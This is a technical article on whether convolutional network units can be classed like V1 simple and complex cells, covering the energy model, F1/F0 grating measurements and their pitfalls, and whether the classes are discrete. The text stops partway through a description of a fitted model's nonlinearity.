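# Classifying convolutional network units by invariance and selectivity, and the comparison with simple and complex cells

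## Simple cells, complex cells and the units of a convolutional network

Simple cells and complex cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Both respond to edges and bars at a particular orientation. A simple cell responds only if the edge is also in the right place, whereas a complex cell keeps responding when the edge shifts slightly. Convolutional neural networks, image-recognition models whose design is partly based on this finding, consist of many artificial neurons called units. As with the cells, researchers test which changes to an image alter a unit's response and which leave it nearly the same. They can use the results to sort units into classes and compare a network with the visual cortex, provided that the classes are real and not a by-product of the measurement.

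### The cells in the cat's cortex

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from single neurons in forty anaesthetized cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. They classed 233 of 303 cells as simple and 70 as complex, based on each cell's receptive field, the region of the retina or visual field where light can influence its firing. They used small spots to map the excitatory regions, where light raised the firing, and the inhibitory regions, where light suppressed it.

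A cell counted as simple if it met four criteria. Its map divided into distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effect of light added up within a region, so a large spot confined to it had more effect than a small one. The two kinds of region opposed each other, so light covering both had little or no effect. The map also predicted, at least roughly, how the cell would respond to other shapes, stationary or moving. The regions lay side by side with straight boundaries, which explains the cell's preference for an orientation. In a common type, a narrow excitatory strip ran between two inhibitory flanks. A slit of light that just filled the strip drove the cell best, and tilting the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it.

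The small-spot method failed with complex cells. One cell did not respond to round spots of any size but responded to a thin horizontal slit anywhere in a field 3 degrees across. Widening the slit weakened the response, although summation within a region should have strengthened it. Another cell preferred vertical edges and responded to them anywhere in a region about 16 degrees long, but its response depended on which side of the edge was bright. It fired when the light came on if the left side was bright, and when the light went off if the right side was bright.

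*What simple and complex cells compute* (Carandini, 2006) points out that Hubel and Wiesel defined a complex cell as any cell that was not simple. A class defined this way can include quite different cells, and Hubel and Wiesel themselves listed four types of complex field and said their system was not rigid. Their count of 233 simple cells is also uncertain, because they studied 117 of them mainly with moving stimuli, without a full map, and allowed that some of these might have shown complex properties on further study. Later researchers largely replaced the four criteria for simple cells with a ratio computed from responses to drifting stripes, and they still dispute whether the two classes are discrete.

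Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell pools the output of many simple cells with the same preferred orientation but different positions. Suppose that the simple cells all prefer vertical edges and that their fields are staggered along a horizontal line. A vertical edge anywhere in the combined area will excite at least one of them, which in turn excites the complex cell, whereas a horizontal edge will excite none. The scheme also accounts for the effect of a wide slit, which spills into the opposing flanks of the simple fields and so cancels their responses. Hubel and Wiesel called the proposal tentative and warned that it "should not be interpreted literally". They also noted that complex cells are "in a sense less selective" than the simple cells that supposedly feed them, although up to this stage each set of neurons had been more selective than its inputs.

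### From pooling to the energy model

Carandini describes how Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst turned both descriptions into quantitative models in 1978. They modeled a simple cell as a linear filter followed by rectification. The filter sums the light intensities in the image, weighted by the receptive field. Rectification then subtracts the firing threshold and sets any negative result to zero. In one of their cells the threshold was about 8 spikes per second, so a filter output equivalent to 12 spikes per second would produce a firing rate of 4. They modeled a complex cell as the sum of the rectified outputs of several such filters.

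These filters differ in phase. A grating is a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes, and its phase is the position of the stripes within one cycle, given as an angle. A shift of a quarter of a cycle is 90 degrees, and a shift of half a cycle swaps light and dark. The usual model of a simple cell's filter is a Gabor filter, a small patch of such stripes that fades out towards its edges.

The energy model of the complex cell takes two Gabor filters with the same place, orientation and stripe width but with phases 90 degrees apart, squares their outputs and adds them. If the outputs are a and b, the response is E = a² + b². Now show the pair a grating of phase φ. One filter is symmetrical and the other antisymmetrical, so one output follows the cosine of φ and the other the sine:

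a = A cos φ and b = −A sin φ

E = A² cos² φ + A² sin² φ = A²

The response no longer depends on the phase, only on A. Since A depends on the contrast of the grating and on how well its orientation and stripe width match the filters, the response is still selective for orientation and stripe width. With real Gabor filters, the two amplitudes are not exactly equal. The difference is negligible if the standard deviation of the fading envelope is half a cycle, but if it is a fifth of a cycle, the energy at the best phase is about 19 per cent higher than at the worst.

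If a cell rectifies and adds the outputs of four filters 90 degrees apart in phase, without squaring them, the sum is A(|cos φ| + |sin φ|), which varies between A and 1.41A as the grating moves. With eight filters 45 degrees apart, the variation shrinks to about 8 per cent. A cell can therefore come close to phase invariance without squaring if it draws on enough phases, and *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex* says the pair of filters is probably a compact description of a much larger pool of similar ones.

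Hansard and Horaud (2020), in *A Differential Model of the Complex Cell*, distinguish models that pool over position, like Hubel and Wiesel's, from models that combine phases at one position, like the energy model. They find the pooling scheme too general because it doesn't limit the positions or orientations of the pooled filters. The energy model is more constrained but suits stripes better than richer structure such as curved edges. Squaring also makes the energy model respond the same way to an edge and to that edge with light and dark exchanged. The cell with the 16-degree field did not respond this way, and a pool of simple cells that all prefer the bright side on the left would at least respond differently to the two edges.

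### Convolution, channels and pooling

A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights, again called a filter, at every position of an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most common function, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its role is roughly that of a neuron's firing threshold.

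The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, or feature map. A unit is a channel's output at one position. A layer with 64 channels, each 56 positions high and 56 wide, has 200,704 units but only 64 sets of weights. All units in a channel respond to the same patterns and differ only in their receptive fields, the parts of the image that can affect them. In deeper layers, a filter takes input from all the channels of the layer below, so it can combine different features at the same place.

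A pooling layer processes each channel separately. It replaces the values in each small window of neighbouring units with their largest value (max pooling) or their average. The window usually moves two or more positions at a time, a distance called the stride.

A row of eight pixels can illustrate this. The filter below subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so it detects a change from dark (0) to bright (1). Max pooling then takes the seven resulting units in pairs and drops the last one.

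| Image | Channel after filter and ReLU | After max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |

### Equivariance, invariance and selectivity

In the middle column, the pattern of responses moves one place each time the edge moves one pixel. This is equivariance, which means that transforming the image transforms the layer's response in a matching way. It is a property of the whole channel, and convolution produces it with any weights, trained or random, apart from two exceptions. The first occurs at the border. Many networks surround the image with zeros, so a filter for the opposite change, from bright to dark, would respond at the right-hand border in all three rows, where bright pixels meet the padding. That response stays in place while the edge moves. The second exception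 comes from the stride. In the right-hand column, the first one-pixel shift changes nothing and the next moves the response a whole place, so the pooled map follows the image exactly only for shifts of two pixels.

Invariance means that a single unit's response stays nearly the same under a stated transformation. The third unit of the channel has no invariance here because its response falls from 1 to 0 at the first shift. The middle pooled unit gives 1, 1 and 0, so it is invariant to one shift of one pixel but not to a second. Convolution alone does not provide this invariance, so either the designer builds it in, as here, or training has to produce it.

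Confusing a unit with its channel can invalidate a classification. If a researcher scores a channel by its largest response anywhere in the map, shifting the image will not change the score for any filter, apart from the effects of borders and strides, so every channel will seem invariant to position. The test therefore has to follow one unit at a fixed position in the map.

A unit is selective to the degree that it responds strongly only to certain images. A unit whose weights are all zero is perfectly invariant, because it gives the same output for every image, but it has no selectivity. Anselmi and Poggio (2014), in *Representation Learning in Sensory Cortex*, prove a separate theorem for each property. Their model stores all the transformed versions of a template image, such as all its shifts, takes the dot product of a new image with each, and records the distribution of the results.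 Shifting the new image changes only the order of the results, so the distribution stays the same. This proof holds for any template, even a random pattern, so it cannot guarantee that two different images get different distributions. Telling images apart requires several templates, and the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of images. The invariance is exact only if the stored set of transformations is complete, so pooling over a few neighbouring positions gives the limited invariance seen in the table.

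### From the neocognitron to the common analogy

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) brought the distinction between simple and complex cells into network design. It describes a network that recognizes patterns regardless of position, with layers that alternate between S-cells, modelled on simple cells, and C-cells, modelled on complex cells. The S-cells form planes, and all the cells in a plane apply the same input weights at different positions, like the units in a channel of a modern convolutional network. An S-cell outputs zero when its summed input is negative, as a ReLU does. When a pattern shifts, another S-cell in the same plane responds in place of the first. Each C-cell receives fixed connections from a group of neighbouring S-cells in one plane and responds strongly whenever at least one of them does, so it responds as before after a small shift.

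Learning changed only the inputs to the S-cells. Fukushima hand-wired the connections that made the network tolerate shifts in position. He stacked several pairs of S-cell and C-cell layers, with receptive fields that grew at each stage until those of the last C-cells covered the whole input. After training without labels, each of the last C-cells responded to only one of the training patterns, wherever it appeared. A separate parameter set the strength of inhibition onto the S-cells. Stronger inhibition made these cells more selective for their features but less tolerant of distorted shapes, so the parameter's value had to be a compromise. Fukushima conceded that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy does not hold in its original form, since some complex cells receive direct input from the relay station between the eye and the cortex, but he still used it as an approximate description of the main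 flow of information.

HMAX, a later model of object recognition in the cortex, also alternates simple and complex units, and it matches measured neurons more closely. In the version described in *Realistic Modeling of Simple and Complex Cell Tuning in the HMAX Model* (Serre and Riesenhuber, 2004), the simple units (S1) are Gabor filters in four orientations and 17 sizes. Each complex unit (C1) takes the maximum over S1 units of one orientation at neighbouring positions and in two or three adjacent sizes, so it tolerates changes of size as well as position. All the Gabor filters have the same phase, and Serre and Riesenhuber use differences in position to approximate differences in phase, which they call a crude approximation. To support using the maximum, they cite recordings from complex cells in cats, in which the response to an optimal and a non-optimal bar shown together closely matched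 the response to the optimal bar alone.

Anselmi and Poggio trace modern convolutional networks back through HMAX and Fukushima to Hubel and Wiesel. They describe these networks as similar to HMAX but otherwise unfaithful to the anatomy and physiology of the visual pathway. The common statement that convolution layers act as simple cells and pooling layers as complex cells comes from this lineage. It fairly describes where the design came from, but it is a hypothesis about trained units, because the operation a layer performs does not determine how its units respond.

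Whether a pooling unit responds to phase like a complex cell depends on how much of a cycle its window covers. In Serre and Riesenhuber's model, the window spans about two cycles of the finest stripes and nine tenths of a cycle of the coarsest. Pooling windows in convolutional networks are often only two positions wide. If a first-layer filter has stripes that repeat every eight pixels, a shift of one pixel changes the phase by 45 degrees. Without pooling, the filter's rectified response to a matching grating is zero over 180 degrees of phase. Taking the maximum of two neighbouring units only reduces this to 135 degrees. The window would have to cover all eight positions before the response varied by less than a tenth. A unit in the second convolution layer, however, can combine channels. If training has produced four first-layer filters with the same stripes at phases 90 degrees apart, and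 the unit gives them equal positive weights, its response never falls below 70 per cent of its maximum. Judged by response to phase, this convolution unit would be classed as complex and the two-position pooling unit as simple.

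## Measuring a unit's sensitivity to phase with gratings

The phase responses of the last two hypothetical units followed from their assumed weights, but a researcher has to measure how a trained unit responds. The usual method, which comes from recordings in the visual cortex, is to show the unit a grating, shift the stripes through one full cycle, and compute the F1/F0 ratio. F1 is the part of the response that rises and falls once per cycle, and F0 is the mean response.

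### Where the ratio comes from

Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst (1978), in *Receptive Field Organization of Complex Cells in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, moved gratings across the receptive fields of complex cells. A cell that adds up light linearly should fire in step with the passing stripes. If it is silent at rest, it cannot fire any less, so its response is a wave with the lower half cut off, and F1/F0 is 1.57. The complex cells instead usually responded with a steady rise in firing, with F0 larger than F1, unless the stripes were very wide.

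De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982), in *Spatial Frequency Selectivity of Cells in Macaque Visual Cortex*, classified 343 cells by whether the ratio was above or below 1, the point at which the modulated part of the response equals the mean. About 61 per cent of the cells lay above 1, clustered around 1.57, and the rest lay around 0.5. These two clusters may not amount to two distinct classes. Every cell that was clearly simple by Hubel and Wiesel's mapping had a ratio above 1. Later authors usually cite Skottun and colleagues (1991) for the same boundary.

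### Choosing the unit and the grating

The researcher chooses one channel at one position, preferably near the middle of the map, where the receptive field excludes the padding at the image border, and records the unit's response after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, the output of a linear filter without a bias swings equally far above and below zero, so F0 is zero and the ratio has no finite value.

A network's architecture limits how large a unit's receptive field can be. Each layer widens the field by (filter width − 1) × the distance in image pixels between neighbouring inputs to that layer. Many ResNet models begin with a 7 × 7 convolution of stride 2, a 3 × 3 max pooling of stride 2 and a 3 × 3 convolution. The receptive field is 7 pixels wide after the first of these layers, 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 after the second and 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 after the third. The weights near the edge of the field may be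 close to zero, so showing small grating patches at a grid of positions is a useful way to find where the unit responds.

The next step is to find the grating that drives the unit best. Tanaka and Nakamura (2013), in *Information maximization principle explains the emergence of complex cell-like neurons*, searched exhaustively for each unit of a model with 20 × 20 pixel input patches. They tested every combination of 5 radii, 400 centres, 18 orientations, 5 spatial frequencies (stripe cycles per unit of distance) and 18 phases, a total of 3.24 million gratings. There is no time for this in an animal, so De Valois and colleagues fixed the orientation and drift rate before they varied the spatial frequency. A joint search is usually feasible in a network. It must include phase, because a simple unit may not respond to its preferred orientation at the wrong phase.

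Whether a unit is classified as simple or complex can depend on the spatial frequency of the grating. Movshon and colleagues recorded a complex cell whose response rose and fell as wide stripes passed but stayed almost steady for narrow ones. A pool of filters at different positions behaves in the same way. Suppose a unit adds the rectified outputs of four identical filters, spaced a quarter of a cycle apart for stripes of the preferred width. For those stripes, its F1/F0 is 0. Doubling the stripe width halves the spacing to an eighth of a cycle and raises the ratio to 1.03, provided the filters still respond to the wider stripes.

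F1 and F0 can also peak at different frequencies, so picking the peak of either one would bias the ratio. De Valois and colleagues therefore used the three frequencies with the largest F1 and F0 combined. *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells* (Nowak and Barone, 2009) used the single frequency with the largest response by either measure. Calculating a network unit's ratio at the best frequency and at its neighbours takes little computation and shows whether the unit's class changes.

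### Computing F0, F1 and F2

Experimenters recording from neurons use drifting gratings, partly because neurons adapt to a still image. Tanaka and Nakamura used stationary gratings at successive phases instead, because their model's response doesn't depend on earlier stimuli. The same substitution works for any feed-forward image network. Testing a video model requires a moving grating, and the model's response may also depend on the grating's speed and direction.

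Let the N phases be φₖ = 360° × k/N, for k = 0 to N − 1, and let rₖ be the response at each. Then

F0 = (1/N) Σ rₖ

F1 = (2/N) √[(Σ rₖ cos φₖ)² + (Σ rₖ sin φₖ)²]

F2, the second harmonic, has the same formula as F1 with 2φₖ in place of φₖ. It measures how strongly the response rises and falls twice per cycle.

If no response is negative, F1/F0 lies between 0 and 2. It approaches 2 when the unit responds only in a narrow range of phases, as happens when a threshold sets the response to zero for more than half of the cycle. *Binocular Neurons in Parastriate Cortex* reports ratios mostly between 1.6 and 2.0 for simple cells, a little above the value for a plain rectified filter. Such a threshold is one possible reason for the difference.

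Published ratios are not all on the same scale. Tanaka and Nakamura multiply by a different constant, so that a rectified sine wave scores 2 instead of 1.57. Their values are therefore 1.27 times the usual ones, and their boundary of 1 corresponds to 0.79 on the usual scale. A unit with a ratio of 0.9 on the usual scale would be classified as complex by the usual rule but simple by theirs.

### Four model cells

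Four model cells illustrate what the ratio detects. The calculations use the formulas with a continuous range of phases and a peak filter output of 1, and are not results from a published study.

A single rectified filter responds with cos φ when that is positive and with zero otherwise. The mean response over the cycle is 1/π, or about 0.32. F1 is 1/2, because the filter passes half of the cosine wave. The ratio of F1 to the mean is (1/2) ÷ (1/π) = π/2, or about 1.57.

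The energy model responds equally at every phase, so F1 and the ratio are 0.

A unit can also sum two rectified filters of opposite sign, one responding to a light bar where the other responds to a dark one. Its response is |cos φ|, which is the same at any phase as it is half a cycle later. Because cos φ and sin φ change sign over that half cycle, the terms in the F1 formula cancel in pairs and the ratio is 0, as in the energy model. However, this unit's response still varies with phase, falling to zero at 90 and 270 degrees.

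The sum of four rectified filters a quarter of a cycle apart also has a ratio of 0, but it never drops below 71 per cent of its maximum.

| Model cell | F0 | F1 | F1/F0 | F2/F0 | Minimum ÷ maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rectified filter | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.57 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Energy model | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two rectified filters of opposite sign | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Four rectified filters, 90° apart | 1.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

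F1/F0 alone can thus classify a strongly phase-sensitive unit as complex, because the ratio is zero for any unit that responds identically when light and dark are swapped, however much its response varies at the phases in between. A report of F1/F0 should therefore include F2/F0 or the minimum-to-maximum ratio. The minimum-to-maximum ratio is safer for a network, whose responses usually contain no noise, because it also reflects the four shallow dips in the last cell's response, which F2 does not.

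The first stage of Tanaka and Nakamura's network contains pairs of units with sign-inverted receptive fields, and training gave the two members of each pair nearly equal weights onto the second stage. Almost all second-stage units had ratios below 1. The one they describe in detail had a ratio of 0.02 and responded at every phase. The low ratios don't show that the other units do too, because equal weights within the pairs bring F1 close to zero even in a unit that falls silent twice per cycle. In their simplified second model, the units receive the absolute value of each first-stage output, so F1 is zero before any training. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* (Lian, Almasi and colleagues, 2021) criticizes several other models for a similar shortcut. Those models use a function that treats positive and negative filter outputs alike, which builds in part of the invariance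 that learning is supposed to explain.

The ratio is more informative when the network has no such symmetry built in. Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2022), in *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity across species*, measured it in a two-layer convolutional network with 100 channels per layer. All first-layer units were classified as simple. With max pooling over 2 × 2 neighbouring positions between the layers, the second layer had about as many simple as complex units. Pooling over 2 × 2 groups of channels at a single position produced no complex units, whereas combining the two kinds of pooling produced a high peak at a ratio of 0. The histograms show that pooling changed F1, but a unit in that peak could resemble either the energy model or the opposite-sign pair.

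Physiologists have a second test that would separate these two, in which they hold a grating still and repeatedly swap its light and dark stripes. De Valois and colleagues did this at eight phases and found null positions, where neither version of the grating made the cell respond, in simple cells but not in complex cells. In an image network, the two versions are phases half a cycle apart, so a sweep of 16 phases includes this test. The opposite-sign pair has null positions, so the test would group it with the simple cells.

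The second harmonic (F2) has a different meaning in that experiment. A complex cell responds to both versions of the grating, so it responds twice per flicker cycle. *Extraclassical receptive field phenomena & short-range connectivity in V1* therefore treats a dominant F2 as the mark of a complex cell. That F2 describes change over time, whereas in a sweep over phase, a perfectly invariant unit has no F2, and a large F2 means that the unit is sensitive to phase.

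### How the test goes wrong

**Resting activity.** A network unit with a positive bias responds to a plain grey image, and this response inflates F0. If the bias equals the filter's amplitude, the response is 1 + cos φ and the ratio is exactly 1. Any larger bias pushes the ratio below 1, which classifies this linear filter as complex. A similar effect may explain the low ratios in *Strong surround antagonism in the dLGN of the awake rat* (2012), which studied the relay station between eye and cortex. The ratios averaged 0.66, with F0 taken as the whole mean firing rate, although the cells followed the drifting stripes well. De Valois and colleagues subtracted the response to a blank screen, but subtraction can inflate the ratio. Subtracting the grey response from 1 + cos φ leaves an F0 of zero and an infinite ratio. Ratios above 2 are a sign of this problem. Plotting the phase curve with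 the grey response as a line across it resolves most such cases.

**A grating larger than the receptive field.** Many units and neurons have inhibitory regions around the area that excites them, so a grating that is too large can weaken their response. *Non-linearity of spatial integration varies across layers of primary visual cortex* describes a simple cell whose membrane voltage modulation peaked with a grating disc 1.9 degrees across and was 19 per cent weaker with a disc of 16.5 degrees. A ring-shaped grating with a 1.9-degree hole evoked no response, which confirmed that the receptive field did not extend beyond the hole. In Tanaka and Nakamura's network, 396 of 400 second-stage units responded less when the radius was 6 pixels larger than the best one. If the response falls as the patch grows, the remedy is to use the size that gave the largest response. A patch that is too small is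 also misleading, because it may reach only one of the filters that a complex unit pools.

Testing only four phases can hide a unit's sensitivity to phase. At 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, the opposite-sign pair gives 0.71 each time and looks invariant, but at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees it gives 1, 0, 1 and 0. For a single rectified filter, four phases yield a ratio anywhere from 1.41 to 2, depending on where the sweep starts. With 16 phases, the range shrinks to between 1.56 and 1.59. Repeating the sweep from a starting point half a step later tests whether there are enough phases, because the result should barely change if there are. Computing each grating afresh is also better than sliding one image by whole pixels, since stripes with a period of four pixels allow only four such shifts.

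**Striding and aliasing.** If a unit adds the rectified outputs of one channel at four positions spaced four pixels apart, stripes with a period of four pixels have the same phase at all four positions, so the pooling has no effect and the ratio is 1.57. With a period of five pixels, the phase differs between positions and the ratio drops to 0.39. A jump like this between neighbouring frequencies suggests that the stride is the cause. The pixel grid also sets a limit. At two pixels per cycle, shifting the phase changes only the contrast of the stripes, and even the energy model's response drops to zero twice per phase cycle. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, and used gratings coarse enough for the patch grid to represent without aliasing.

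When a grating barely drives a unit, the ratio is one small number divided by another, and the threshold can determine the class. Suppose that a unit's input at contrast c is c(1 + 0.2 cos φ) and its threshold is 1. At a contrast of 2, in arbitrary units, the response is 1 + 0.4 cos φ and the ratio is 0.4. At a contrast of 1, only the top half of the wave exceeds the threshold, and the ratio is 1.57. *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* reports a shift in the same direction in earlier recordings from V1 neurons, whose responses became more simple-like as contrast declined. Nowak and Barone left out cells whose peak response was below 3 spikes per second. A comparable floor for a network unit might be a tenth of its highest response to a large set of photographs. Units below that floor may respond more strongly to corners, textures or whole objects,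 and are better left unclassified.

A unit that adds red and subtracts green receives no net input from grey stripes, so it can look unresponsive while reacting strongly to colour photographs. Gratings that alternate between red and green, or between blue and yellow, will usually bring out the response, so the search for the best grating should include the colour pair.

Some studies average a channel's responses over all positions before analysing them. This fails for the same reason as scoring a channel by its largest response: shifting the stripes only changes which unit receives which phase. When a grating covers the image, a channel made entirely of rectified filters therefore scores about 0, even though each filter has a ratio of 1.57.

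Mohan and colleagues average responses over all patches and then take the root mean square over four phases. This suits their aim of measuring orientation selectivity, but the averaged responses could not be used to sort units by their sensitivity to phase. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) computed F1/F0 for the 108 output values of networks trained to predict the activity of neurons in mouse V1, using stationary gratings that filled the frame. Before interpreting a low ratio from such an output, one needs to know whether the network averages over positions before producing it. If it does, the ratio has to be measured at a single position in an earlier layer that still has a spatial map.

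## Deciding whether units form two classes or a continuum

If a histogram of F1/F0 for every channel in a layer has two peaks, one on each side of 1, the peaks suggest that the layer contains two kinds of unit but do not prove it. De Valois and colleagues found ratios clustered around 0.5 and 1.57 in cortical cells. After Skottun and colleagues (1991) confirmed the two peaks, many physiologists accepted them as proof of two discrete cell types.

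Mechler and Ringach (2002), in *On the classification of simple and complex cells*, argued that two peaks in a distribution don't establish two classes of cell, because rectification at the firing threshold can produce two peaks even if the inputs vary smoothly from cell to cell and form a single cluster. The argument applies equally to a ReLU.

### How one peak becomes two

Suppose that a unit's input, as the phase φ of a grating changes, is m + a cos φ. Here m is the mean input and a is the size of the swing around it. After rectification the response is

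r(φ) = max(0, m + a cos φ)

If m is at least as large as a, the input never falls below zero and rectification changes nothing. F0 is then m, F1 is a, and the ratio F1/F0 is a/m.

If m lies between −a and a, the unit responds only while cos φ is greater than −m/a. Write u for m/a, and let θ be the angle, in radians, whose cosine is −u. The unit is active from −θ to θ, and integrating over that range gives

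F0 = (a/π)(sin θ + uθ)

F1 = (a/π)(θ + u sin θ)

F1/F0 = (θ + u sin θ) / (sin θ + uθ)

When u = 0, θ is π/2 and the ratio is also π/2, or about 1.57, as for a plain rectified filter. As u approaches −1, the unit responds to an increasingly narrow range of phases around the best one, and the ratio approaches 2. Below −1, the unit does not respond.

| m/a | F1/F0 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
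| 0.5 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 1.57 |
| −0.5 | 1.79 |
| just above −1 | close to 2 |

The ratio changes fastest at m/a = 1, where a small step in m/a produces an equal step in the ratio. The same step changes the ratio by less than half as much at m/a = 0, and by a quarter as much at m/a = 2. Units near m/a = 1 are therefore spread thinly over the histogram, while those on either side are packed more closely. The thin region falls at a ratio of 1, where physiologists draw the line between simple and complex cells.

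An example with 1,000 invented units shows the size of the effect. Their m/a values follow a single bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. About 160 of the units never respond, and the rest are distributed as follows.

| F1/F0 | Number of units |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 67 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 242 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 125 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 66 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 74 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 91 |
| 1.5 to 1.75 | 93 |
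| 1.75 to 2 | 84 |

The histogram has two peaks although there is only one population, and they are roughly where De Valois and colleagues found theirs. The depth of the trough depends on the spread of the inputs. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, the trough holds 131 units and the second peak 157, a difference that could easily be missed in a sample of a hundred cells. So rectification can produce two peaks but doesn't always, and a histogram with one peak doesn't prove that the input distribution has only one.

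### The test inside the cell

Priebe and colleagues (2004), in *The contribution of spike threshold to the dichotomy of cortical simple and complex cells*, tested the argument by recording from inside neurons in the cat's visual cortex. These recordings measure the membrane potential, the voltage that has to cross a threshold before the cell fires. The researchers could then calculate the same ratio from each cell's membrane potential and from its spikes. The distribution of the ratio across cells had two peaks for spikes but only one for membrane potential, as Mechler and Ringach had predicted.

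This result removed the main quantitative argument for two classes, but the classes might still reappear if someone measured the layout of receptive fields directly. Hubel and Wiesel had defined simple cells by that layout, and F1/F0 measures it only indirectly. Mata and Ringach (2005) tested this possibility in *Spatial Overlap of ON and OFF Subregions*. They flashed small bright and dark dots while recording from 300 neurons in macaque V1, and mapped where bright dots raised each cell's firing (the ON region) and where dark dots did (the OFF region). The two regions should lie apart in a simple cell and overlap in a complex cell.

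Whether the cells appeared to form two classes or a continuum depended on how the overlap between the two regions was expressed. Most overlap indices had distributions with two peaks, as did F1/F0 in the 98 cells for which it was measured. The distance between the regions' centres, divided by the regions' average size, had a distribution with only one peak. All the measures correlated with F1/F0, so they reflected related properties.

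Mata and Ringach explained the discrepancy with a model in which every cell combines one ON and one OFF region. Only the distance between the regions varies, and its distribution has a single peak. Each region also responds to the opposite kind of dot with 0.4 times the strength and the opposite sign. One of their indices is the correlation between the two maps. If the two regions have equal weight and a Gaussian profile, this correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.19 as the distance grows from 0.5 to 1 standard deviation of the profile, but only from −0.43 to −0.63 as it grows from 2 to 3. Cells with widely separated regions therefore have similar index values and cluster at that end of the index.

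The histogram of distances had a single peak, but it left out cells with only an ON or only an OFF region, because measuring the distance requires both. If those cells form a separate group, the histogram could not have shown it.

Others defend the two classes on anatomical grounds. Priebe and Ferster (2008) note that simple cells are found in layers 4 and 6 of the cortex, where fibres from the thalamus end, and that most of them receive direct input from those fibres. A difference in wiring would be a better reason to distinguish two types than any histogram. Antolík, Cagnol and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex*, built such a difference into a simulation. The simulated layer 4 neurons receive thalamic input patterned like a Gabor filter, with excitation and inhibition in opposite phases. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 connect according to preferred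 orientation but regardless of phase. The layer 4 neurons behave mostly like simple cells, and those in layers 2 and 3 mostly like complex cells.

The simulation shows that two circuits can produce simple and complex cells, but a single circuit can too. *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* describes a network in which every neuron combines direct input, which depends on phase, with input from its neighbours, which together cover all phases. Each neuron's share of direct input is drawn at random between 0 and 1. Neurons with mostly direct input behave as simple cells, those with mostly recurrent input behave as complex cells, and mixed neurons fall in between. In the macaque, the part of layer 4 that receives most of the thalamic input contains simple and complex cells in about equal numbers, so the anatomy does not clearly separate the two types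 either. On present evidence, the ratio alone does not support two types of cell in the cortex, and whether the wiring does is still an open question.

### Testing the units of a network

The equivalent of an intracellular recording is easy to make in a network. The researcher repeats the measurement with the same gratings but reads the value that enters the ReLU instead of the value that leaves it. If batch normalization, a rescaling step, comes between the convolution and the ReLU, the researcher reads the value after the rescaling. In a ResNet, whose blocks add their input back to their output, the last ReLU of a block acts on the sum, so the researcher has to read the value after the addition.

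The ratio is unreliable here because F0 can now be zero or negative. It is safer to record the mean m and the amplitude a separately and plot one against the other for all channels. If there are two types of unit, they should appear as two clusters of points. The angle from the positive m axis to the point (m, a) works well as a single-number measure. It is 0 degrees for a unit that responds equally at all phases, 45 degrees where the ratio after the ReLU would be 1, and 90 degrees for a linear filter without a bias. Beyond 135 degrees, the unit is silent at every phase. A unit that pools two filters of opposite sign also scores 0, as it did on F1/F0, so the phase curve still needs checking for dips.

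Like the overlap indices, such an angle compresses its scale at both ends, so it can create peaks of its own, as any measure can. The macaque data are a reason not to trust a count of peaks that holds on only one scale. An empty range between two groups is much stronger evidence of two classes, because rescaling can thin out a filled range but cannot empty it. In the calculation with 1,000 units, 140 still had ratios between 0.75 and 1.25. If a layer with several hundred channels had none in that range, rectification alone would be a poor explanation for the gap.

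The usual statistical check is Hartigan's dip test. It measures the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. A small p-value means that a single-peaked distribution would rarely produce so large a difference. A large p-value means only that the data are compatible with one peak, which is often true of small samples even when the population has more than one.

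The sample size for the test is the number of channels, not the number of units, because all units in a channel give nearly the same ratio away from the border. Including every unit of a 64-channel layer would turn the histogram into 64 narrow spikes, and the test would strongly reject a single peak for a reason unrelated to cell types. If 64 values are too few, training the same network several times from different random weights will provide more.

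Combining units from different layers causes a similar error. The input to a first-layer ReLU is a linear filter's output plus a bias, so these units tend to cluster near 90 degrees, while units in a deeper layer may be largely insensitive to phase. A histogram of both layers together can then have two peaks even though neither layer does on its own. The peaks would reflect a real difference in network depth, not two types of unit within the same layer.

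### A continuous parameter fitted to neurons

Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, fitted a small convolutional model to each of 168 neurons from areas 17 and 18 of the cat's cortex. They used the neurons' responses to thousands of photographs and did not use gratings to define the classes. The model applies one filter at every position, passes the results through a nonlinear function, and sums them with weights that form a Gaussian patch over the receptive field. A rectified power function then converts the sum to a firing rate.

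The nonlinear function is a ReLU, except that it multiplies negative inputs by a number α, fitted along with the filter, instead of setting them to zero.

G(x) = x for x > 0, and αx for x ≤ 0

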